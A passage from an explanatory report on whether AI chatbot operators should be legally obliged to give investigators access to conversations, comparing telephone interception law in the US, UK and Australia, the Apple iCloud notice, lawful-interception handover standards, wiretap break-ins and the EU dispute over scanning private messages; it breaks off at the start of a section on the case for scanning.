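# Mandatory access to private AI conversations: what interception law and the EU message-scanning dispute can teach

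## What would mandatory access to AI conversations mean?

Mandatory access to AI conversations would legally require companies that run AI chatbots to be able to give investigators what users type and what the chatbot replies. Telephone companies already have a similar obligation to build their networks so that police with a lawful order can listen in. Governments have tried for years to extend this obligation to messaging apps whose encryption prevents even the operator from reading messages, and the EU has been debating proposals to make such apps scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. This question hardly came up for chatbots until 2026 because the companies could read nearly everything. Some chatbots now run in a way that prevents their operators from reading conversations, and whether the law should allow this is an open question.

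### What happens to a message

When someone types a question into ChatGPT, the chatbot of the US company OpenAI, their phone encrypts it, scrambling the text so that nobody along the route, such as the café's wifi operator or the internet provider, can read it. OpenAI's servers must unscramble the question on arrival because the language model that writes the answer works on plain text. The servers then encrypt the answer and send it back to the phone, which displays it.

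OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page promises that content is "encrypted at rest and in transit between you and OpenAI". Encryption in transit protects content only until it reaches OpenAI, and encryption at rest protects the stored copies from thieves but doesn't stop the company from reading them. According to heise online's *Confer* (January 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta can read along with conversations on the common chatbots if they need to.

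The company usually also keeps a copy of the user's prompts and the model's replies, called the chat log. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a chat stays in the user's account until the user deletes it, and is then removed from the company's systems within 30 days unless OpenAI must keep it longer for security or legal reasons. OpenAI may also keep a "temporary" chat, which never appears in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Because the company can read the text, it can check it for signs of crime, violence or other prohibited use, which is called misuse monitoring. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) reports that software scans conversations at OpenAI and human reviewers look at what the software flags.

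A message between two people on WhatsApp or Signal also passes through a company's servers, going from the sender to the platform and then to the recipient (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024, *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI*). Without further protection, the platform could read all of it. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles the message and only the recipient's device holds the secret key that unscrambles it, so the platform forwards text it cannot read. An outsider must be unable to learn even which letter the message begins with, or whether it contains a given word. A hacker who breaks into the platform gets only scrambled text, as does a police officer with a warrant for the platform's copy.

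End-to-end encryption is harder to apply to chatbots than to messages. Matthew Green (2025), in *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*, points out that messages and backups were comparatively easy to protect because servers only had to store them or pass them on. A chatbot has to process what the user writes, and the more powerful models are too big for most phones. Some mathematical methods can compute on encrypted text, but Knodel and Fábrega (2025), in *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*, judged them still unable to run large models efficiently. The company's server is therefore ordinarily one of the two ends of the conversation, and encrypting the connection doesn't hide the messages from the company.

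### Four duties

People who argue about "access" may mean any of four legal duties, and they often defend one with reasons that support another. The subject also shifts quickly. *The Privacy and Surveillance Risks of AI Chatbot Reporting to Police* (2026), an episode of The Law Bytes Podcast, describes how Canadian debate moved within about ten days from a single act of violence to police reporting obligations and then to the regulation of AI.

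The most familiar kind of mandatory access is a duty to hand over existing records. Investigators obtain an access order (a warrant or other legal demand for a particular user's data), and the company searches its records and delivers what it finds. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026) reads US law on stored communications as already covering chatbots in this way, including both prompts and replies. The order need not name the user. Stanford CIS (2025) discussed a case in which investigators asked OpenAI for whichever account had entered one specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy replies. If the company has no record to deliver, it has still complied.

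A capability duty closes that gap by obliging the company to build and maintain its systems so that it can carry out access orders. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, describe it, for chatbots, as the state asking the provider "to retain the capacity to read". Nobody has to read anything until an order comes, but the duty applies from the design stage and rules out some designs altogether.

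A duty to search requires no suspect. The company must scan its users' conversations for specified illegal material, and nearly all of those users will have done nothing wrong. In the EU debate, the legal instrument for this is a detection order.

A duty to report would require the company to tell the police, without being asked, about a user who seems dangerous. OpenAI already makes such reports voluntarily when a reviewer sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A legal duty would replace the company's threshold with one set by legislators.

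A person can consistently accept warrants, and even a capability duty, while rejecting any search of people under no suspicion. In practice, though, one requirement can create pressure for another. A duty to report covers only what the company knows, and a company that does not search its users' conversations knows very little. A legislature that wants reports will therefore be tempted to require searching as well, and searching requires the text to be readable somewhere, either on a server or on the user's own phone.

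### One conversation under each duty

Martin, an invented user, has lost his job at a warehouse. On a Monday evening he asks an ordinary chatbot when the shifts change there, and then how he could get a weapon past the entrance. He writes that he will attack his former colleagues on Friday of the following week. The chatbot answers the first question and refuses to answer the second, and the company that runs it stores the log.

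The first possibility is that the company only has to hand over conversations it already has. On Monday night the text is on its servers, and no one but Martin has read it. That won't change unless the police come to suspect him for some other reason. If his sister rings them on Wednesday, they can ask a judge for an order, serve it on the company and read both questions and both replies, possibly before the attack. Otherwise, they will read the log afterwards, as evidence. Martin might also have deleted the chat on Tuesday. Under retention rules like OpenAI's, police who served a warrant that week could still get it, but two months later they probably could not.

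A capability duty changes almost nothing for this chatbot, because the same officers still read the same log at the same time. It matters if Martin has chosen a chatbot whose conversations the company itself cannot read. Without the duty, his sister's call leads to a warrant that produces none of what he wrote, and the police have to try his phone instead. Under the duty, the company could not have offered the chatbot in that form to Martin or to its other users, whom nobody suspects of anything. Depending on how the law is drafted, the company might also have to pass on whatever Martin types from Wednesday onwards, as a telephone company does with a wiretap.

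Under a duty to search, software examines Martin's words on Monday evening, seconds after they arrive, along with everybody else's. The statute would determine whether a company reviewer or a public authority sees them next. His words are hard to assess because they are new. Green notes that finding copies of a known illegal image takes no AI, whereas detecting something like grooming in a text takes a system that understands what people are talking about. Detecting plans for an attack also takes such a system, and a novelist working on a thriller may ask the chatbot much the same things. Suppose that ten million people use the service and ten of them are planning an attack. A filter that catches nine of the ten, and wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand, produces nine real alarms and about ten thousand false ones. These figures are made up and a real filter might do much better,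 but attackers are so rare that even a good filter will mostly flag innocent people.

Now suppose the company must report. Its own monitoring flags Martin on Monday, a reviewer reads the conversation on Tuesday morning, and if it meets the legal threshold, she has to pass it on. Police could be at his door that evening, ten days before the attack, even if his sister said nothing. If the company had done no monitoring, it would not have known about the conversation and would have had no duty to report it. The outcome also depends heavily on the threshold. Martin's case is easy because he named a date. If he had asked only about the shifts and the entrance, he would not have met a strict threshold, while under a loose one police would have visited the novelist as well.

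Only searching and reporting can alert the police to Martin before anyone else suspects him. Handing over data, with or without a capability duty, helps the police with people they are already looking for or crimes that have already happened. Someone who says "this would have stopped the attack" is usually arguing for searching or reporting, even when the bill being debated is about capability.

### The case for access and the case against

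Investigators have good reason to value chat logs. US prosecutors cited a suspect's ChatGPT history when they charged him with starting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles (Malkin 2026, *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence*), and a lawyer quoted by ABC17 News called such conversations "a treasure trove for law enforcement agencies". In other cases, a report came before the violence. In Florida, according to Waldvogel and De Vynck, OpenAI alerted the FBI to a user who had allegedly told ChatGPT repeatedly that he would rape and murder his former girlfriend. Police arrested him in May 2026, and he pleaded guilty to stalking and making electronic threats.

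Victims' families point to cases that companies did not report. OpenAI banned the attacker's account eight months before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but did not tell the police, Mother Jones (2026) reported. New lawsuits over the shooting allege that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies the claims, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, cite the same failure as a reason for Canada to regulate consumer chatbots immediately. OpenAI could read the conversations and had flagged them, so the case most directly supports a duty to report. It supports a capability duty only indirectly, because the company could not have decided whether to report chats it was unable to read.

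Privacy advocates start from what people confide to AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, expects people to stop asking questions such as "how to get abortion pills" or "how to escape an abusive relationship" if they believe that others may read them. The EFF does not oppose all access, but says police should get a warrant for a particular user's data and companies should fight bulk demands in court. The two sides therefore agree on much of the duty to hand over what exists, and disagree mainly about the other three duties.

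The security objection to mandatory access is that anyone who finds the means of access can use it. Green recalls that the hacking group Salt Typhoon got deep into US telephone networks by compromising the systems built for wiretaps. A readable archive also attracts people with lawful purposes. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, observes that the same stored conversation can be exposed through police referral, government demands, civil lawsuits and data breaches, and cites a federal court order requiring OpenAI to hand twenty million ChatGPT conversations to its opponents in a copyright case.

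Both sides rely on the fact that people are unusually frank with chatbots. "There's no guessing at what your thought process is," Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told Waldvogel and De Vynck. This worried Price, but a prosecutor could welcome it. On proportionality, Christakis and Swire ask whether the benefit to investigations justifies the harm to the overwhelming majority of users, whose conversations are of no interest to the police. They also doubt that investigators are as short of evidence as they say, given the location records, device metadata and cloud backups they can already obtain.

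Until recently much of this was hypothetical, because a capability duty would have required the big chatbot companies only to keep doing what they already did. That changed on 13 May 2026, when Meta launched Incognito Chat, which, according to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026), "not even Meta" can read. It is an operator-blind chat, which runs in a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a server designed so that the server's operator cannot read its contents. Martin could still meet a refusal there, because the model and its safety filters run inside the enclave, but neither his question nor the refusal would reach Meta's reviewers. There would be no chat log for his sister's call to lead to, and no record of what the model had told him. The lack of a record troubles even people who like the privacy. Alan Woodward, a security expert at Surrey University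 quoted by MyJoyOnline from a BBC report, thinks that what people ask an AI should stay private, but sees a risk that nobody will answer for what the AI replies. A capability duty would now require Meta to change or withdraw a product it is rolling out on WhatsApp.

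## How do interception duties on telephone and messaging companies work?

Telephone companies in the United States have had a capability duty since the 1990s. Before that, police needed little help from the company to wiretap a suspect, because they could clip a listening device to the copper wires that ran to the suspect's house. Digital exchanges, call forwarding and mobile phones ended this, since calls no longer travelled along one predictable wire. Congress responded in October 1994 with a law that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, was meant to preserve officials' ability to carry out electronic surveillance despite new digital technologies.

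### What American carriers must be able to do

The U.S. Congress's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA, 1994) requires carriers to have four abilities. A carrier must be able to isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them as they happen, "to the exclusion of any other communications". It must be able to supply the signalling data that shows where each call came from and where it went. It must be able to send both the communications and the data to a location outside its premises. And it must do all this without alerting the subscriber or exposing anyone else's calls.

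The power to wiretap comes from other statutes, mainly the Wiretap Act of 1968, not from CALEA. CALEA refers throughout to "a court order or other lawful authorization" that investigators must already have. Even with an order, an employee of the carrier must activate any wiretap inside the carrier's exchange, because investigators are not allowed to do it themselves.

CALEA also leaves the engineering to the companies. No law enforcement agency may use it to dictate a particular design or to forbid a carrier from introducing a feature. A carrier that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant. If no standard exists, the carrier may still launch its service, but it must meet the four requirements. For equipment installed by 1 January 1995, the government offered to pay for the changes, and Congress authorised $500 million to do so. For newer equipment, the carrier normally pays.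 It can ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, to find that compliance is not "reasonably achievable". The FCC must then consider, among other things, the price of home telephone service and the privacy of other people's calls. If the FCC agrees and the Attorney General declines to cover the extra cost, the carrier is excused from making the changes.

The 1994 statute exempts "information services" from the duty. These are services that store, process, retrieve or generate information over a telecommunications link. Congress expressly included electronic messaging in this category, so a service like WhatsApp is exempt. Whether a chatbot is also exempt is a separate question.

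Under CALEA, a carrier must decrypt a customer's communication only if it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. If a customer encrypts her calls with her own software, the carrier can hand over the encrypted version. If the carrier sells an encrypted calling service and keeps the keys on its servers, it must decrypt the calls. But if the keys exist only on customers' handsets, it has no duty to decrypt, even though it designed the service. CALEA therefore allows American telephone companies to offer end-to-end encrypted calls, though some people cite it as a precedent for banning services that the provider can't read.

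CALEA's coverage has expanded once in an important way. In 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to apply the law to the internet. The statute lets the FCC treat a service as a carrier if it replaces "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service" and if covering it is in the public interest. In 2005 the FCC used this clause to cover companies that provide broadband over their own lines, and internet telephone services that can both call ordinary numbers and receive calls from them. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2006, and the companies had to comply by May 2007.

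The interception duties did not extend to apps that merely run over the internet. If the FBI tapped the broadband line of Martin, the invented user who told a chatbot about his planned attack, it would learn when his phone exchanged data with the chatbot company's servers and roughly how much, but it could not read his questions because they travel encrypted.

### One wiretap, from court order to delivery

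Carriers and police forces need a common format for handing over what a tap collects. In Europe, the standards body ETSI provides one. Its *Lawful Interception (LI); Handover interface for the lawful interception of telecommunications traffic* (2018) divides the interface into three channels: HI1 for administration, HI2 for data about the communication, and HI3 for its content. Suppose the carriers in Martin's country use this standard, and after his sister's call on Wednesday the police want to listen to his phone calls as well as read his chat log.

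1. The police apply to a judge, who signs an order that gives Martin's number and the dates on which the tap may start and must end.
2. Over HI1, the police tell the carrier which number to intercept, for how long, and where to deliver the results. The two sides agree on a reference number, which will label everything that follows.
3. An employee of the carrier checks the order and enters Martin's number into an administration system, which instructs the exchanges to look out for it. The carrier confirms to the police that the tap is live.
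4. When Martin's phone rings, the network connects the call as usual and makes a copy. The copy goes to a "mediation function", a system that translates the network's internal signals into the standard format.
5. HI2 delivers the data about the call, such as the caller's number, the start and end times and, for a mobile phone, the location of the cell. Each record carries the reference number, a timestamp and a code that links it to the right call.
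6. HI3 delivers the sound, labelled with the same reference and code, so that software at the police monitoring centre can match the voices to the record of the call.
7. When the order expires, the carrier removes Martin's number and confirms over HI1 that the tap has ended.

The *Handover interface for Lawful Interception (LI)* from 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile network standards, describes delivery over HI2 and HI3 in much the same way. Because the two channels are separate, a judge can authorise less than a full wiretap. If the order covers only whom Martin calls and when, the carrier uses HI2 and leaves HI3 off. 3GPP also requires carriers to be able to keep different agencies' taps strictly separate, so that two police forces can watch Martin at once. If he calls someone who is also under surveillance, the carrier handles each of them as a separate target.

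This works because the call passes through the carrier in a form that anyone can play back. If Martin makes the same call over WhatsApp, the tap on his line still works, but HI3 delivers encrypted data that nobody at the monitoring centre can turn into speech.

### The UK extends the duty to online services

The UK responded by applying its law to the companies that run the apps. *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary give a "telecommunications operator" a technical capability notice, a capability duty written for one company at a time. An operator is anyone who offers, or plans to offer, a service that helps people create, manage or store communications sent over a network. The Home Office's *Notices regime code of practice* (2025) gives webmail, messaging apps and cloud services as examples, and adds that an online marketplace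 counts to the extent that it lets its users message each other. The company can be abroad as long as it serves people in the UK.

Before giving a notice, the Home Secretary must consult the company and consider the likely benefits, the number of users, the cost and the technical feasibility. A Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must then approve the decision as necessary and proportionate. The government must contribute something to the company's costs. The notice lapses after two years unless the Home Secretary renews it with a commissioner's approval. According to the code, companies with fewer than 10,000 users will not receive notices to build interception capabilities, though they may still have to carry out a warrant. As in the United States, investigators need a separate warrant or other authorisation before they can use the capability.

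Under CALEA, an American carrier does not have to decrypt communications if it never had the key, whereas the UK test is who applied the encryption. A UK notice can require a company to maintain the ability to remove protection that it, or a contractor on its behalf, has applied, as long as this is reasonably practicable. The company does not have to remove the encryption when it receives the notice, but it must be able to do so when it receives a warrant. This wording could allow a notice that forces a company to redesign a service it had deliberately built to keep itself from reading users' messages.

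Parliament tightened the scheme in 2024. A company that disputes a notice can ask for a review and need not comply during the review, but it also may not make changes in that time that would reduce its ability to help investigators. The Home Secretary can also require companies that have assisted with warrants to report certain changes to their services in advance. Nobody at the company may reveal a notice's existence without permission, so if a notice kept a messaging app from adding end-to-end encryption, its users would not find out.

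### Apple and the iCloud notice

The best-known notice concerns iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple encrypts the files there but holds the keys by default, so it can open an account for police who bring a valid order. Users who switch on Advanced Data Protection keep the keys for most of their data, including backups and photos, only on their own devices, so Apple cannot give police a readable copy of that data.

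On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British government had served Apple with a notice (Administrative Court Blog, *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press*, 2026). Later that month Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in the UK. It also brought a claim before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears such cases, as did the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty. A court document based on "assumed facts", which let the judges consider the law without the government admitting anything, described a far broader order than newspapers had supposed. According to Computer Weekly, it covered all the data that users store on iCloud, not just data in accounts with Advanced Data Protection. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that the order would also have given the UK access to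 the data of customers anywhere in the world.

The American government objected. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand. By October the Financial Times had reported that the Home Office issued a new order in September that covered only British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

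For almost two years the government refused to say whether any notice existed, arguing that a yes or no would damage national security. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected this argument and confirmed that Apple had received a notice. The three judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), listed newspaper reports that cited Home Office sources and senior British officials. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, they inferred that the government had authorised the briefings behind those reports. They concluded that official confirmation would tell hostile actors little they did not know. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, quotes the judges as writing that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew.

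The notice's content remains secret, and the tribunal has not ruled on whether the notice is lawful. The parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple argues that the Act cannot be used to regulate the security a company offers its customers, and that the notice interferes with human rights more than its aim requires. New users in the UK still cannot switch on Advanced Data Protection. UK users who already had it will have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but as of late November Apple had set no deadline.

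A government spokesperson told the journalist Alexander Martin (*UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, 2026) that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that "The online world is no different." This is a good defence of warrants but a weaker defence of the notice, because a judge who lets the police into one house does not oblige builders to keep a key to every house they sell. The telephone is a better precedent for the government, since carriers do maintain the means to tap any customer. The spokesperson also said the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help. That fits ordinary iCloud accounts, but for accounts with Advanced Data Protection, Apple would have to regain an ability it deliberately gave up.

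Alexander Martin observes that Apple appears to have complied with the notice by withdrawing the feature from the UK. The visible effect is that millions of people under no suspicion can no longer buy a phone and end-to-end encrypt its backups. A company with less money and fewer other markets might have built what the government wanted without the public finding out.

### Australia's bar on "systemic weakness"

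Australia tried to write a limit of this kind into the statute itself. Its Assistance and Access Act, passed in December 2018, applies to a wide group of "designated communications providers", including app developers, device makers and websites with users in Australia. Agencies can ask these providers for voluntary help. A technical assistance notice can compel a provider to use abilities it already has, and a technical capability notice can compel it to build new ones. The Attorney-General and the communications minister must both approve a capability notice, but a judge need not. As in the UK, investigators still need a warrant for the data itself.

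No request or notice may make a company build a "systemic weakness" into its product, or stop it from repairing one. The ban expressly covers new ways of decrypting protected data. The Act defines a systemic weakness as one that affects "a whole class of technology", and excludes a weakness that the company introduces selectively into a particular person's technology. Even a selective weakness is banned if it would endanger the security of other people's information.

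Much depends on what counts as a class. If an agency wanted to read one suspect's messages through a doctored update sent only to his phone, the Act would probably treat the weakness as selective. But once a company had built the means to send such updates, it could use them against any customer, and engineers would call that systemic. James Renwick, then Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, reviewed the Act in 2020 and recommended clearer definitions and independent approval of compulsory notices by a tribunal. A company facing a capability notice can demand an assessment by a technical expert and a retired senior judge before it has to build anything.

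| | US: CALEA (1994) | UK: capability notices (2016 Act) | Australia: 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Telephone carriers, broadband providers and internet telephony linked to ordinary numbers; not information services | Almost any communications service used in the UK, including foreign ones | Almost any communications service, device maker or app developer with users in Australia |
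| Who approves | Congress imposed the duty on all carriers; a court authorises each wiretap | Home Secretary, with a Judicial Commissioner's approval | Capability notices: Attorney-General and communications minister; assistance notices: agency heads |
| Who pays | Government for pre-1995 equipment; usually the carrier afterwards | Government contributes; never nothing | Government normally covers reasonable costs |
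| What is secret | Individual wiretaps; the duty itself is public | The notice's existence and contents | The notice's existence and contents, with up to five years in prison for disclosure |
| Encryption | Carrier decrypts only if it supplied the encryption and has the key | Notice may require the ability to remove encryption the company applied | No notice may require a systemic weakness or a new means of decryption |

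As these laws have extended to more kinds of company, it has also become harder for the public to find out what companies must do. CALEA sets out publicly what every US carrier must do, but the British and Australian laws show only what the government might require, which makes it difficult to judge whether the safeguards work. Canada's Bill C-22 follows the newer British and Australian approach.

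### When somebody else uses the wiretap

The strongest practical evidence about such systems comes from two break-ins. In Athens, unknown intruders tapped about a hundred mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network from the summer of 2004 until March 2005, including those of the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and several of his ministers. Prevelakis and Spinellis (2007) reconstructed the operation in *The Athens Affair*. Vodafone's exchanges, made by the Swedish company Ericsson, contained lawful interception software that had arrived with an upgrade, but Vodafone had not bought the separate management system for ordering and tracking taps. The intruders planted a program that operated the interception software directly and sent copies of the calls to a set of prepaid phones. Without the management system, there was no official list of taps to compare with those actually running. The company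 discovered the program only after a change the intruders made interfered with the delivery of text messages.

The American case is larger and its details are less clear. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government, had broken into several large American telecoms companies and might have reached the systems they use for court-ordered wiretaps. In November the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, copied information subject to court-ordered requests, and intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them involved in government or politics. By the end of December the White House had counted nine affected American companies. In August 2025 the FBI said the campaign had reached about eighty countries.

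A foreign intelligence service that can see whom the FBI is tapping can learn which of its agents the FBI has discovered. Advocates of access seldom mention this harm to investigators. However, the official statement did not say that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems, so Green's account of the break-in goes further than officials have confirmed. Hackers who control much of a telephone network can also do great harm without any interception interface. Athens is a clearer example of the danger of interception systems, because the intruders there spied through the interception software itself.

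In response to Salt Typhoon, CISA advised senior officials and politicians in December 2024 to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA already obliged carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception. The FCC withdrew that ruling in November 2025 under new leadership, which considered it a misreading of the law.

### Can targeted access be built safely?

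Both break-ins involved systems that handled calls in readable form. Adding access to end-to-end encryption safely is a different problem, and computer scientists have been unusually united about it. Fifteen specialists, including Green and several inventors of modern cryptography, wrote *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015) in response to the FBI's and the British government's calls for access. The paper makes three technical objections.

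Good messaging systems create temporary keys and destroy them after use, so that a thief who steals a phone's keys today cannot decrypt last year's messages. A company that must be able to decrypt messages later has to keep keys, or copies of them, that the system would otherwise destroy. Providing access also makes the system more complex, and complex systems contain more mistakes. The access system would be especially hard to test, because it would have to work in secret and with many different products. Its keys would also be a very valuable target, because whoever stole them could read everything they protected.

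The paper's political objection may be the hardest to answer. A messaging company has users in a hundred countries, and if it can decrypt messages for the FBI, it can also decrypt them for governments that jail journalists. Someone would have to decide which requests are legitimate. The first British notice to Apple, which reportedly covered customers worldwide, shows that the problem also arises between close allies.

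Intelligence agencies reply that nobody sensible is asking for a master key. In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, Levy and Robinson (2018), two senior technical officials at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, accepted that governments cannot expect to succeed every time and should not have unlimited access to people's data. They wrote that the company, rather than the state, should carry out each request. They also outlined a method, which became known as the silent participant or "ghost", that would leave the encryption itself unchanged.

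The idea relies on how group chats work. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla share an encrypted group. When Anna writes a message, her phone gets a list of the group's members and their devices' public keys (the codes for locking messages to those devices) from the company's server. It then encrypts the message so that Ben and Carla can open it. If the police have a warrant against Ben, the company adds a police device to the list, and Anna's phone encrypts the message for that device too. The app would normally announce the new member, so the company would also have to suppress the announcement. The conversation stays end-to-end encrypted, but in the officials' words it has "an extra 'end'". They compared this to the crocodile clips that police once attached to telephone wires.

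In May 2019, 47 companies, organisations and experts, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp, rejected the proposal in an open letter. Encryption protects Anna only if she knows whose keys she is using, and the method requires the company to deceive her about this. Although the warrant would be targeted, every copy of the app would have to be capable of hiding a participant, since the company cannot know in advance whose chats a judge will want. A dishonest employee, a hacker or another government could then use the same function. Apps have also started to include automatic checks that alert users when the server supplies a key it shouldn't, and the company would have to weaken those too.

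The agencies have a decent answer to part of this. Users already trust the company's server to list group members accurately and send honest updates, so a company willing to betray its users could do so today. But using that power every week for police forces in many countries is very different from holding it and never intending to use it. Regular use needs staff, procedures and exceptions, and an intruder can exploit each of them. No large messaging service is known to have built a silent participant, so neither side can point to a record of how one performs.

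Many of the critics would rather have the police hack a suspect's phone under a warrant, using flaws that already exist. The GCHQ officials dislike this option. According to The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*, they warned that it conflicts with demands for governments to disclose every vulnerability they find, since police who rely on a flaw have a reason to leave it open. This objection is serious because the same flaw exposes everyone who owns that kind of phone. Hacking is also slow and expensive, and it sometimes fails, which gives investigators a reason to want something better. The critics see the expense as an advantage because it forces the police to choose their targets carefully.

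## What is the EU dispute over scanning private messages about?

In May 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse that critics call "Chat Control". It would have let authorities order a messaging service to search its users' messages for illegal images and for adults grooming children. Unlike police phone tapping or hacking, these searches would not have started with a suspect. The regulation needs the agreement of the European Parliament and of the Council, where the member states' governments sit. Neither wants the Commission's version any more, but they have spent most of 2026 arguing over what should replace it.

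### What the Commission proposed

Messaging services and companies that store users' files would have had to assess how likely offenders were to use them, and then reduce the risk. If a significant risk remained, a national authority could ask a court or an independent administrative body for a detection order. The order would apply to all or part of a service for up to two years, or up to one year for grooming. The company would have to search everything users sent there and report what it found to a new EU Centre, which would discard plainly unfounded reports and pass the rest to the police.

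An order could target known material, new material or grooming. Known material consists of images and videos that analysts have already identified as illegal. New material is not yet in any database, and finding it can be urgent because someone may still be abusing the child it shows. Grooming often involves no images, so a search for it has to examine what people write. The Commission attached extra conditions to the last two, which are harder to detect. For most services, an authority could demand a search for new images only if an order for known ones was already producing a significant number of reports. A grooming order would cover only conversations that included a child, so the service would have to find out which of its users were children.

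The proposal did not ban end-to-end encryption, and it let companies choose their technology. But to obey an order, an end-to-end encrypted service like WhatsApp would have to give up the encryption or search each message on the user's phone, before encrypting it or after decrypting it. Searching messages on the phone is called client-side scanning. According to Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026), a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org, the Commission's draft relied on it to reach encrypted content.

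### How client-side scanning works

Suppose Anna wants to send Ben a photo through an encrypted app that is under an order to look for known images.

1. Long before this, analysts at a child-protection organisation confirmed that certain images were illegal. Software turned each one into a fingerprint, a string of numbers that is not supposed to be convertible back into the picture.
2. The app's maker puts the list of fingerprints on every user's phone, usually scrambled so that users cannot inspect it.
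3. Anna picks her photo and presses "send". Before encrypting it, the app computes the photo's fingerprint and compares it with the list.
4. If nothing matches, the app encrypts the photo and sends it, and neither Anna nor Ben notices anything.
5. If the fingerprint matches, the app blocks the photo or sends the company a copy. A reviewer may then check it, and if she agrees with the software, the company reports Anna.

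The encryption still works, but software that Anna doesn't control has examined the photo first and can disclose it.

Steps 1 to 3 describe known-content matching. Ordinary computer fingerprints change completely if a single pixel changes, so an offender could defeat them by cropping a picture slightly. Matching systems such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA therefore use fingerprints that stay nearly the same when an image is resized or compressed. This tolerance means two unrelated pictures can match, though they rarely do. In every other match, the software has recognised a copy of a picture that a person has already judged.

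Searching for new images or grooming requires a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to estimate how likely something is to be illegal. Someone must decide how high that probability has to be before the company acts, and a lower threshold catches more offenders but also accuses more innocent people. In 2021 Google's software flagged photos that a father in San Francisco had taken of his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. The photos were new, so no list of known images would have contained them. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account, the New York Times reported in 2022.

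EU law already treats the two techniques differently. Under the temporary rules for voluntary scanning, set out in the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026), a human reviewer must confirm suspected grooming or a previously unidentified image before a company reports it. Software that scans text may only "detect patterns" that point to abuse and must be unable to determine what a conversation is about. If Green is right that detecting grooming requires a system that understands what people are talking about, it is hard to see how a detector could meet that condition.

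### The arithmetic of errors

Martin's case showed that even a good filter mostly flags innocent people when offenders are rare. The number of innocent people flagged grows with the size of the service. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

If a service carries a billion messages a day and one in a million is illegal, it carries 1,000 illegal messages and 999,999,000 innocent ones daily. A filter that catches 90% of the illegal messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones would raise 900 true alarms and about a million false ones each day, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be correct. At one minute per alarm, the company would need more than two thousand reviewers working eight-hour days, and most of the private messages they reviewed would be innocent.

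In general, if *p* is the share of messages that are illegal, *r* the share of those the filter catches and *f* the share of innocent messages it flags, the proportion of alarms that are correct is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Raising the catch rate barely helps in this example, because a filter that missed nothing would add only 100 true alarms and leave the million false ones. For even half of the alarms to be correct, the company would have to cut *f* from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

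Known-content matching can do this. In its impact assessment for the 2022 proposal, the Commission cited an estimate that PhotoDNA wrongly matches no more than one image in 50 billion. At that rate, the invented service would raise one false alarm every fifty days.

Published figures for classifiers are harder to interpret. The Commission's assessment also cited Thorn, an American non-profit that makes detection software, which said its classifier for new images could be set so that 99.9% of what it flagged was illegal. But this percentage depends on how common illegal images are in the collection being searched. To match it on the invented service, the classifier would have to flag fewer than one innocent message a day out of a billion. The assessment also reported 88% accuracy for a Microsoft tool that detects grooming, meaning that reviewers dismissed 12 of every 100 conversations it flagged.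 Neither figure shows how many innocent people a classifier would flag if it scanned every private message in Europe.

Companies can reduce false alarms, for instance by scanning only images or requiring several hits on one account. Requiring several hits helps less than expected because errors cluster on the same accounts. If a classifier wrongly flags one of a parent's holiday photos, the parent probably has many similar photos that could also be flagged.

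Police also receive many reports that describe no crime. In 2024, Germany's federal criminal police office received roughly 206,000 reports through the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. It found that nearly half described nothing criminal under German law. This share doesn't measure how often scanning software makes mistakes, because American companies report according to American law and some of their reports come from people. Still, somebody in Germany had to open about 100,000 files on people who had committed no crime the police could identify.

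### The case for scanning

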